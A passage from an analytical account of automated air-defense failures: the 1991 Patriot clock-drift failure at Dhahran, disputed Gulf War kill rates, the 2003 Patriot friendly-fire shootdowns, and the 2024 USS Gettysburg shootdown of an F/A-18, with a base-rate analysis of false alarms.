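| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

Published distances differ because they are based on different missile speeds. GAO's table implies about 2,000 meters per second, while 3,750 miles per hour is 1,676. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a short explanation on a University of Minnesota website, uses the lower speed and gives "more than half a kilometer." The higher speed is probably closer to the Scud's speed at interception. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) puts a Scud's speed at about 2,000 meters per second at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometers, before the thicker air below slowed it. At either speed, the missile was hundreds of meters outside the gate.

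Skeel, a computer scientist, noticed that the slow clock should have done no harm by itself. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow in the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the prediction would be off by about two millimeters. He attributed the failure to an incomplete software update. When the Army adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles for the Gulf, programmers added a subroutine that converted the clock reading more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

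Skeel does not say who told him this, and GAO's report does not mention the subroutine. But the rounding error alone cannot produce shifts as large as those in GAO's table, so his account is probably right. If it is, the dangerous form of the defect was only months old.

Army investigators said they would never know for certain why Alpha Battery failed, because nobody had recorded its data. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an online summary of an Aviation Week article, repeated a retired Patriot officer's early view that this Scud had flown faster than the software allowed for. GAO's investigators checked the clock explanation against the program code and repeated the key calculations. After running for 100 hours, Alpha Battery probably could not have tracked even an ordinary Scud.

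### From the Israeli warning to the strike

American units were unlikely to discover the drift themselves. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on February 11 their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. It showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running.

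Officials at the office thought the Israelis were unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which was in a software version released on February 16, only five days after the warning.

On February 21 the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but it did not specify how long a run was too long. Alpha Battery had been running for just over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have last restarted on about the day of that message. GAO later calculated that Patriot would lose a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation. By that estimate, Alpha had lost the ability to track Scuds more than three days before the attack.

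According to Saǧlam, the cassettes with the new software left McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey on February 23, without the highest delivery priority, and reached Riyadh the next day. They arrived in Dhahran on February 26, the day after the strike. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. If Saǧlam's dates are right, transport inside Saudi Arabia accounts for only the last two days of the delay, and the corrected software had spent a week in the United States before it left.

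### Why nobody ordered a reboot

The crew could have cleared the clock error without the new software cassettes by turning the computer off and on again, which set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Even a restart every eight hours would have shut a battery down for less than five minutes a day, and six batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and ports, so crews could have taken turns. Installing the new software meant shutting a battery down for at least an hour or two.

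The project office knew that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent in eight hours, which meant 50 percent in 20 hours. GAO made this calculation after the war and found that Army officials had not used the data to work out the limit beforehand. This was the most important omission, because crews could not act on the message without a time limit. The officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

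That presumption had some basis. The Seattle Times reported that crews usually switched the computer off briefly after several hours. This reset the clock, though the crews didn't know that it mattered. The habit would have hidden the fault from American units, and the Patriot program office later said it had attached no significance to the change because "no prior related tracking problems had been seen." Saǧlam presumes that nobody asked the battery crews how long they were actually running their systems. The technicians also had improvements they considered more important to make, and a stopgap may have looked unnecessary with a correction already on its way.

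The Seattle Times reported that the Army had sent crews no alert. GAO, which investigated later and interviewed the officials, found the February 21 message, though the difference hardly mattered for Alpha Battery. Hefley (1992), in *Re*, a forum post from the Software Engineering Institute, argued that engineers were wrong to look only at the arithmetic, because the project office had neither understood how crews used the weapon nor told them forcefully what to do.

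In a related argument, *Machine Failing* blames the accident on a disconnect between Army users and the contractor's programmers. The mistaken assumption about running times is consistent with this. The accident fits the article's wider case against waterfall development less well, since the Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, using reports from the field. If Skeel is right, one of these hurried changes made the rounding error dangerous, so the short development cycles that allowed a quick correction probably also introduced the defect.

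The Dhahran case meets the highest grade of knowledge, in which the failure was understood and a fix was available, except that the engineers understood the cause but not how soon it would disable the weapon. Nobody seems to have knowingly put cost or schedule ahead of the soldiers' safety. People busy with a war classed a fatal defect as minor, although the information that would have corrected them was already in their office.

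In its public statement of June 5, the Army did not mention that a restart might have prevented the failure. Nine days later, Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, director of the Army Staff, wrote in an internal memo that rebooting would have decreased the chance of the error. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by running the system for long periods.

### How many Scuds Patriot hit

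During the war, Patriot's public reputation was close to perfect. Television showed explosions in the night sky over Riyadh and Tel Aviv, and officials described them as successes. About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriots engaged about 44 of them. An engagement means that a battery fired, whether or not it hit the Scud. Alpha Battery did not fire, so any success rate calculated from engagements excludes the war's deadliest Patriot failure.

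The Army lowered its estimate of Patriot's success rate from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992, according to Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* gives a final figure of 52 percent. That figure refers to Scuds destroyed, while the Army's 59 percent seems to count hits. In April 1992 the Army told the committee that Patriot had hit, but not necessarily destroyed, 70 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. With about 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, that works out to 59 percent overall.

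The evidence behind these rates was poor. A Patriot computer displayed a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded where it had calculated the target would be, but the fuse could go off at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill. The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success. In Saudi Arabia it relied on one engineer, who worked there for 24 days and covered about a third of the engagements. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters.

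GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead in about 9 percent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992), a Congressional Research Service report, Hildreth considered only one of the Army's claimed warhead kills well supported at every step. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, its military chief, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

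The physicist Theodore Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis tried to settle the question with television footage. Postol told the House committee that in roughly 25 filmed attempts, all but two to four interceptors had missed by hundreds of meters, when they needed to explode within 5 to 10 meters. Peter Zimmerman, a defense analyst, objected that a video camera takes only 30 frames a second, and a Scud moves so far between frames that a clean hit can look like a late explosion behind it. This does limit how precisely anyone can measure a near miss, but Postol and Lewis counted a clear miss only when the apparent gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Sullivan and colleagues found the technical objections "largely wanting." In Patriot's defense, *Response to Science & Global Security Article* argues that Postol and Lewis's definition of success virtually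 guaranteed that Patriot would fail.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, made a better argument for Patriot. He pointed out that a Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, yet dozens of them had caused little devastation in inhabited areas. But some Scuds that no Patriot engaged also broke up and landed as duds, and many that the Army claimed as kills fell in the desert or the sea. Without recorded data, nobody can determine the true interception rate. The wartime claims of near-perfect success were false, and the firm evidence supports only a few kills.

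Before anyone corrected them, those claims helped justify budget requests for Patriot and wider missile defenses, according to Hildreth. The House committee warned that commanders might send soldiers into a future war believing Patriot would stop almost every missile when it might miss almost all of them. Hildreth also pointed out that the Army's assessment focused on destroyed warheads and did not address why Patriot had launched automatically at false targets. By the committee's count, at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

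There is less evidence that the reputation later made the Army careless. The doubts were public by 1992, and the Pentagon spent more than $3 billion on improvements over the following decade. But Raytheon, the manufacturer, was still advertising Patriot as "combat proven during Operation Desert Storm," according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The article also quotes a British inquiry into a 2003 shootdown, which found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry's published summary does not trace that trust to 1991.

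## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews returned to combat in March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Over the next month, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, because they believed computer reports of missiles that did not exist. An American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an Iraqi one. In the 1991 failure at Dhahran, by contrast, a Patriot computer had discarded a real missile.

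### The Tornado

Early on March 23, local time, a British Tornado bomber was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the plane at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF's inquiry, which drew on the plane's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It is the fullest public account of any incident in this group.

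The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. Their orders allowed this. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

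The computer mislabeled the jet because its criteria for recognizing such a missile were so broad that a jet descending toward its own runway met them. The criteria covered the many missile types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal (2004) that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria."

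A reply from the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 equipment would have prevented the engagement. The equipment worked when ground crew checked it before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the plane answered any query during the mission. It thought a power supply had probably failed, and some failures of that kind gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the switches at the right times and saw nothing wrong. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

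The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but it may have mattered less than that finding suggests. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, Mode 1 would have failed too, and loading the codes would not have helped.

The missing codes may have resulted from a larger communications problem. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF reply.

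The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. The inquiry considered them fully trained, but only on generic threats, not on those Iraq posed or in spotting false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without considering the Patriot batteries' positions or the areas their missiles could reach.

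US Central Command said that the transponder failure had caused Patriot to misidentify the plane, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that Patriot's wide criteria and loose rules of engagement had contributed as well. The British version is more convincing. Transponders fail in every air war, and a failure removes only one sign that a plane is friendly. Patriot's criteria led it to classify the plane as a missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire based on that classification alone.

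### The F-16

On March 25, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the plane. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile, which damaged a Patriot radar but hurt nobody. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the soldiers, recalled that "we all thought we were under Iraqi mortar attack," according to a Register article in the AI Incident Database.

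Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. UPI (2003) attributes a similar account to The Washington Post, which said the crew were sheltering from artillery. If this is right, nobody was supervising the weapon for a brief period. But the public evidence is limited, and the Defense Science Board mentions only that an American pilot fired on a battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

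### The F/A-18 and the order to "ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby, as Hawley describes. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. UPI reported that Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British officer, assured his aircrews that there was now "no danger of inadvertent engagement."

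Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq, to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last email home he had described the air routes that kept pilots clear of "the army's Patriot batteries." The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings on what followed, and Hawley adds the part about the launchers:

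1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command center, which marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
3. The tactical director at the command center gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare.
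4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. They destroyed his plane within seconds and killed him.

There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track, which operators called a ghost track. Hawley believes the interceptor flew toward this ghost track, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet. According to Central Command's summary, which does not explain how the error occurred, the crews mistook the jet itself for a missile. Both accounts may describe the same event, since radars following a jet could have generated the false track near it.

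Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators at both batteries and the command center "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. If interference between the radars created the track, that confidence was misplaced, because the second radar was contributing to the error and its report did not independently confirm the first.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports, citing Army sources, that an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone in the crew could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's system reclassified the second F/A-18 in White's flight from an unknown aircraft to a missile. That crew had more time because they were farther back. They had orders to launch, but their officers held fire and examined the data, and the pilot lived.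 The next day, the screen at the battery that had killed White showed 15 missiles at once. The officers there had authority to shoot but chose not to trust the system.

These details come from unnamed soldiers, and the data that could confirm them does not exist. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's recorders were working. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Army also lacked recordings from its own batteries in 1991, and spent years arguing over the results.

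An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, soldiers had violated the "proper procedures for obtaining launch status," but Central Command decided against discipline. Hawley's view is more convincing, because the safeguard that commanders added after the Tornado shootdown gave one order two meanings, and the director had seconds to remember the second.

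Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all when no Iraqi plane took off during the war. But a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either plane, because both crews' computers had labeled the planes as missiles.

### How a mode built for nuclear war came to run among friendly aircraft

The Army at first told its units not to use Patriot's automatic mode, which came from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles. The Army made an exception in the 1991 Gulf War to defend against Scud missiles, and Patriot shot down no friendly planes in that war.

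One possible reason is that crews in 1991 had stricter orders. UPI, citing published reports, says that Patriots were then on "weapons hold," under which a crew may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Riggs reports that in 2003 the units he saw were on "weapons free," and that a battalion could launch without asking anyone above it. Weapons hold might have stopped the shot at White, if the battalion had needed an order from above, but it would not have protected the Tornado, because the Patriot crew fired on it in self-defense.

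Hawley thinks the absence of accidents in 1991 did harm. The Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and began to trust the automatic mode in circumstances that didn't justify it. It used less experienced crews and gave them less training. It also changed what they trained for. In a briefing on the lessons of the 2003 war, obtained by Government Executive, the Army admitted that its officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking aircraft had "atrophied." An Army inquiry later criticized the training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

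By 2003, an exception made for Scuds had become the normal way to run a Patriot battery. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone decided to use Safeguard's logic where more than a thousand allied aircraft flew each day. Each step was defensible by itself. Commanders assigned Patriot to missile defense in Iraq, and intelligence officers were warning of chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board thought that largely automatic operation would be needed in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war.

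### What the Army had on record

Several of the failures that led to the two shootdowns were already on record, at different grades of knowledge.

The oldest known problem was poor identification of friendly aircraft. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles while both IFF and radio were jammed. Patriot batteries "fired on" the friendly planes half the time, according to a master's thesis cited by UPI. The figure fell to 6 percent when IFF was working, which is still high for a force flying hundreds of missions a day. After a 1993 test of air defenses in crowded airspace, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, called the results "disturbing" and the level of simulated fratricide unacceptable. In a 1995 report, Coyle traced some problems to the services' use of different message formats and methods of matching tracks.

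More recent exercises in the Middle East had shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified. The Army briefing listed some of the causes. Transponders jammed when too many systems queried them at once, and not every unit had continuous access to the shared picture of the airspace. "There are too many points of failure," it concluded. One of these was the IFF processor, which crews kept kicking because it sat at the base of the radar panel. The Army had put out a flier asking them to watch their feet.

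The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board said it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" to produce a robust fix.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing*, writes that operational testing had also identified the risk of the error that killed the Tornado's crew, in which Patriot mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in the operators' training. This is the most damaging item on the list, because a warning would have been easy to add to the training and the Patriot crew had a minute in which to remember it.

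Soldiers reported the false missile tracks before the invasion began. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen them, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the Army could have minimized the problem by doing so. Units in Kuwait soon had the same trouble. Riggs's team was in a battalion's operations center when an incoming missile appeared on the screens and a Raytheon employee burst in shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer was sending higher command daily reports on the false tracks. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer could not reproduce the fault for crews to practice recognizing. The rules for reporters prevented Riggs from publishing any of this at the time, and White's father says that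 nobody warned the pilots.

The Army therefore had users' reports of false tracks, though apparently no fix. By late March that battalion already knew about the ghost tracks, which *Machine Failing* treats as the relatively unpredictable part of the story. They may have been hard to predict for the engineers who designed the radar.

A 1995 study suggested a simple way to reduce one kind of fratricide. In its simulations, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected routes for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. If Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide would fall by 86 percent and no more enemy aircraft would get through. The delay would work only for targets that the computer had labeled as aircraft, because a crew who believed that a missile would hit them in about a minute could not wait that long to fire.

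### Hawley's warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on a project about automated command systems at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defense school. He concluded from research on automation and his earlier work on Patriot that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode. He urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, but by his account "got nowhere." He wrote a paper, "The Human Side of Automation," to focus the discussion. The project ended late that year and he moved on.

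After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists then told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

The published evidence supports a weaker claim about what Hawley foresaw. The 1992 paper was never released in its original form, and the updated version that Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 discusses the shootdowns, so it cannot show what he had foreseen. The better evidence is a research note he published in 1994, from work done in 1992 and 1993. In it, Hawley named Patriot as a weapon whose operators had become supervisors of a computer. He warned that badly designed automation could lead to "catastrophic system failure," and that its drawbacks would be most apparent in critical moments and at a high tempo of operations. This describes the position of both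 crews quite well. But Hawley also called automation essential to air defense, and he proposed only a program of research on a simulator. An official who read the note would have learned that crews might fail to catch the computer's mistakes, but Hawley did not identify those mistakes or recommend switching automatic mode off.

Hawley was right about why the operators would be a weak safeguard, but the test results and the soldiers' reports are stronger grounds for blame than his paper because they had recorded the particular errors that the operators would need to stop.

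*Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon won a contract to modernize it in 1985 and followed the waterfall model. This explanation fits the persistence of the identification problem and an earlier GAO finding that the Army had gone ahead with Patriot production despite major problems in tests. It explains less about the loss of the Tornado. The missing communications equipment, the unloaded codes, the silent transponder failure and the failure to send a warning from Jordan to Kuwait had little to do with how Raytheon wrote software.

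### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Even a very accurate system would have produced a worrying share of false alarms in Iraq, because real missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The board gives the ratio of friends to enemies as 4,000 to one, though these figures give about 4,600 to one.

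Suppose that Patriot recognizes every real missile, and that it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on some small fraction *p* of flights. Then:

share of missile alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *p*)

| Flights that cause a false alarm | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
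| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Even if the computer had been right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights in this war, a crew who believed all its alarms would have fired at nine missiles and 41 friendly aircraft. With an error on one flight in 10,000, they would still have fired at about four friendly aircraft. The last row shows what happened in Iraq, counting only the false alarms that ended in a shootdown.

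The same computer's alarms would deserve far more trust in a war with more enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, an error rate of one flight in 1,000 would still have produced 41 false alarms, but 96 percent of all alarms would have been real. "Trust the system" could therefore be sound advice for the mass attack that the designers had in mind but bad advice in Iraq. How much a crew should trust an alarm depends on how many enemies are in the sky, which the label on a track does not show.

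The calculation is rough. Many flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed in view of several of the 60 or so batteries, so the board put the number of possible sightings in the millions. Some false tracks may not have come from real aircraft. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right, most of the missile symbols crews saw were false, and crews rejected nearly all of the false ones. Human supervision worked much more often than the two shootdowns suggest, but a single missed error could bring down a friendly aircraft.

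### How well Patriot did against missiles

The board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success," and the evidence is much better than in 1991. Data from other sensors allowed the board to declare eight of the nine engagements successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. Riggs reports that the first interception, on March 20, protected an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. The targets were easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991 because they were slower and did not break up in flight, but commanders wanted to intercept them at high altitude, over large areas, in case they carried chemical weapons.

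Published counts of these engagements disagree, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | 9 engagements | Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas |
| Hawley | 2 of 11 were fratricides (18%) | The nine missiles and the two aircraft shot down |
| *Machine Failing* | 3 of 12 were friendly fire (25%) | The same 11 and the F-16 incident |

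Hawley's figure better measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, because Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident. He calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements," which is imprecise because the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

The number of missiles Iraq launched is less certain. UPI reported 14, of which Patriots engaged nine. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson who said that Patriots destroyed nine and let six more fall because of where they were going to land. NBC News reported at least 10 hits out of 17. The board's figure of nine engagements is the safest, because the board investigated after the war and had classified briefings. Estimates of interceptors fired range from 22 to 24, roughly two per target.

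### Restrictions and repairs

After White's plane was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The risk this created was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

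The Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually. It added that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units," meaning batteries cut off from their headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado largely had been. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control. The British also changed their own equipment and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for any IFF failure. According to FlightGlobal, the RAF planned to give its whole Tornado GR4 fleet newer IFF equipment by mid-2007.

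Identification took much longer to improve on the American side, where Patriot was still having trouble with Mode 5 ten years later.

Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right, which he considers its most important change. He also credits it with increasing oversight of decisions to fire, adding incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and teaching operators how to question a label before acting on it.

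The deeper problems remained 14 years later. The Army had added lessons to the old courses without lengthening them much, and had not adopted the new training methods that specialists recommended. It still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts at managing an air battle. When events departed from the script in tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had killed three allied aircrew in Iraq.

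## USS Gettysburg and the Red Sea shootdown, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected with minor injuries. The other narrowly missed a second jet. Gettysburg's crew thought both planes were anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels who had been attacking ships in the area. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down.

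The Navy released its 152-page investigation on December 4, 2025, along with reports on three other accidents during Truman's deployment. It redacted the Gettysburg report most heavily of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The public version describes the equipment faults in some detail but leaves out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

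### The night of the shootdown

Truman's strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week. As air defense commander, Gettysburg coordinated the whole group's defense against aircraft and missiles, but it had rejoined the others only three days earlier. Air Force Times reconstructs the evening from the investigation, using Greenwich time, three hours behind local time.

The group launched its first strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. on December 21. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them. The carrier's air wing had prepared a briefing on air defense, but the air defense commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the switch surprised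 him and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

Shortly before 11:25 p.m., jets were still returning to the carrier Truman, but Gettysburg's crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. A new shift had taken over in Gettysburg's combat information center, where sailors monitor the radar and control the weapons. The remaining jets appeared on their screens as "unknown," and the crew decided that they were cruise missiles.

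The first jet was carrying fuel for other planes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how the jet's pilot saw the launch and assumed the target was a Houthi drone, until the missile turned toward the jet. The second jet, which had recently refueled from the first, was about a minute behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, kept a hand on the ejection handle and told the other crew member to "give it one more second." The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it after the missile's motor burned out. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

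A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Around the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had labeled a missile. Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, did not order them to stop for almost five minutes.

Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He would have had to act quickly, because Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The five-minute delay was probably more dangerous for the third jet than for the second.

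### What was broken, and why the watch did not know

Gettysburg's crew could recognize a returning American jet through identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a radio data network over which friendly aircraft report their position and identity. The ship also used the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. According to TWZ and Air Force Times, nearly all of these systems were impaired.

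| Source of identification | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | Out-of-date replies, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match up with the shared tracks; down at the time of the shootdown |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses over the previous days; down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that evening; a fault in friendly aircraft's position reports |
| Gettysburg's own radar | Coverage reduced until shortly before the launches, because the ship's helicopter was landing |
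| Airborne radar plane | Trouble with its radar |
| Voice radio | Some messages unacknowledged; conflicting information to pilots from the carrier and the cruiser |

IFF mattered most, because a valid Mode 5 reply would have identified both jets as friendly. Sailors told investigators that the system had failed often during the deployment, with "several types of intermittent failure." An intermittent fault is easier to live with than a permanent one, and harder to track, because a sailor who last saw the equipment working has some reason to think it still is.

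The crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that when the shift changed, the incoming operators did not know about the malfunction. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

An IFF display showing no reply would not necessarily have corrected the crew's belief that they were tracking a cruise missile, because a cruise missile sends no reply either. The crew also mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which made the lack of a reply look even more like evidence of an attack.

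### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Over the whole deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. They had trained together beforehand, but one strike group official told investigators that the group sail had lasted two days and that when something did not work, everyone had to "move down the list" without trying again.

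The ship had also been out of service for years. The Navy had wanted to retire several cruisers in 2012 to save money, but Congress refused and paid to modernize them instead. GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024), published five days before the shootdown, reports that the Navy cut each ship's crew from about 350 sailors to 45 during the work to reduce personnel costs. According to WHRO (2025), a Virginia public broadcaster, Gettysburg's full crew came back only 12 to 18 months before the ship deployed in September 2024.

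Navy inspectors found several parts of Gettysburg's weapons systems inoperable or degraded in January 2024. The Navy fixed several of the problems, and in June the ship spent 18 days at sea and intercepted a target with its updated software. The intercept provided little evidence of whether the ship could recognize a friendly jet, because everyone already knew the target was a target. The crew told GAO they were mainly worried about propulsion and electrical failures.

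The Navy had few other ships for this role. Cruisers are the only ships it designed specifically to command a strike group's air defense, and some of the new destroyers meant to replace them were more than two years late. At the December 2025 briefing, a senior Navy official said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, but insisted that fleet commanders certify ships to deploy only if they are manned, trained and equipped.

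### What the Pentagon's testers had found

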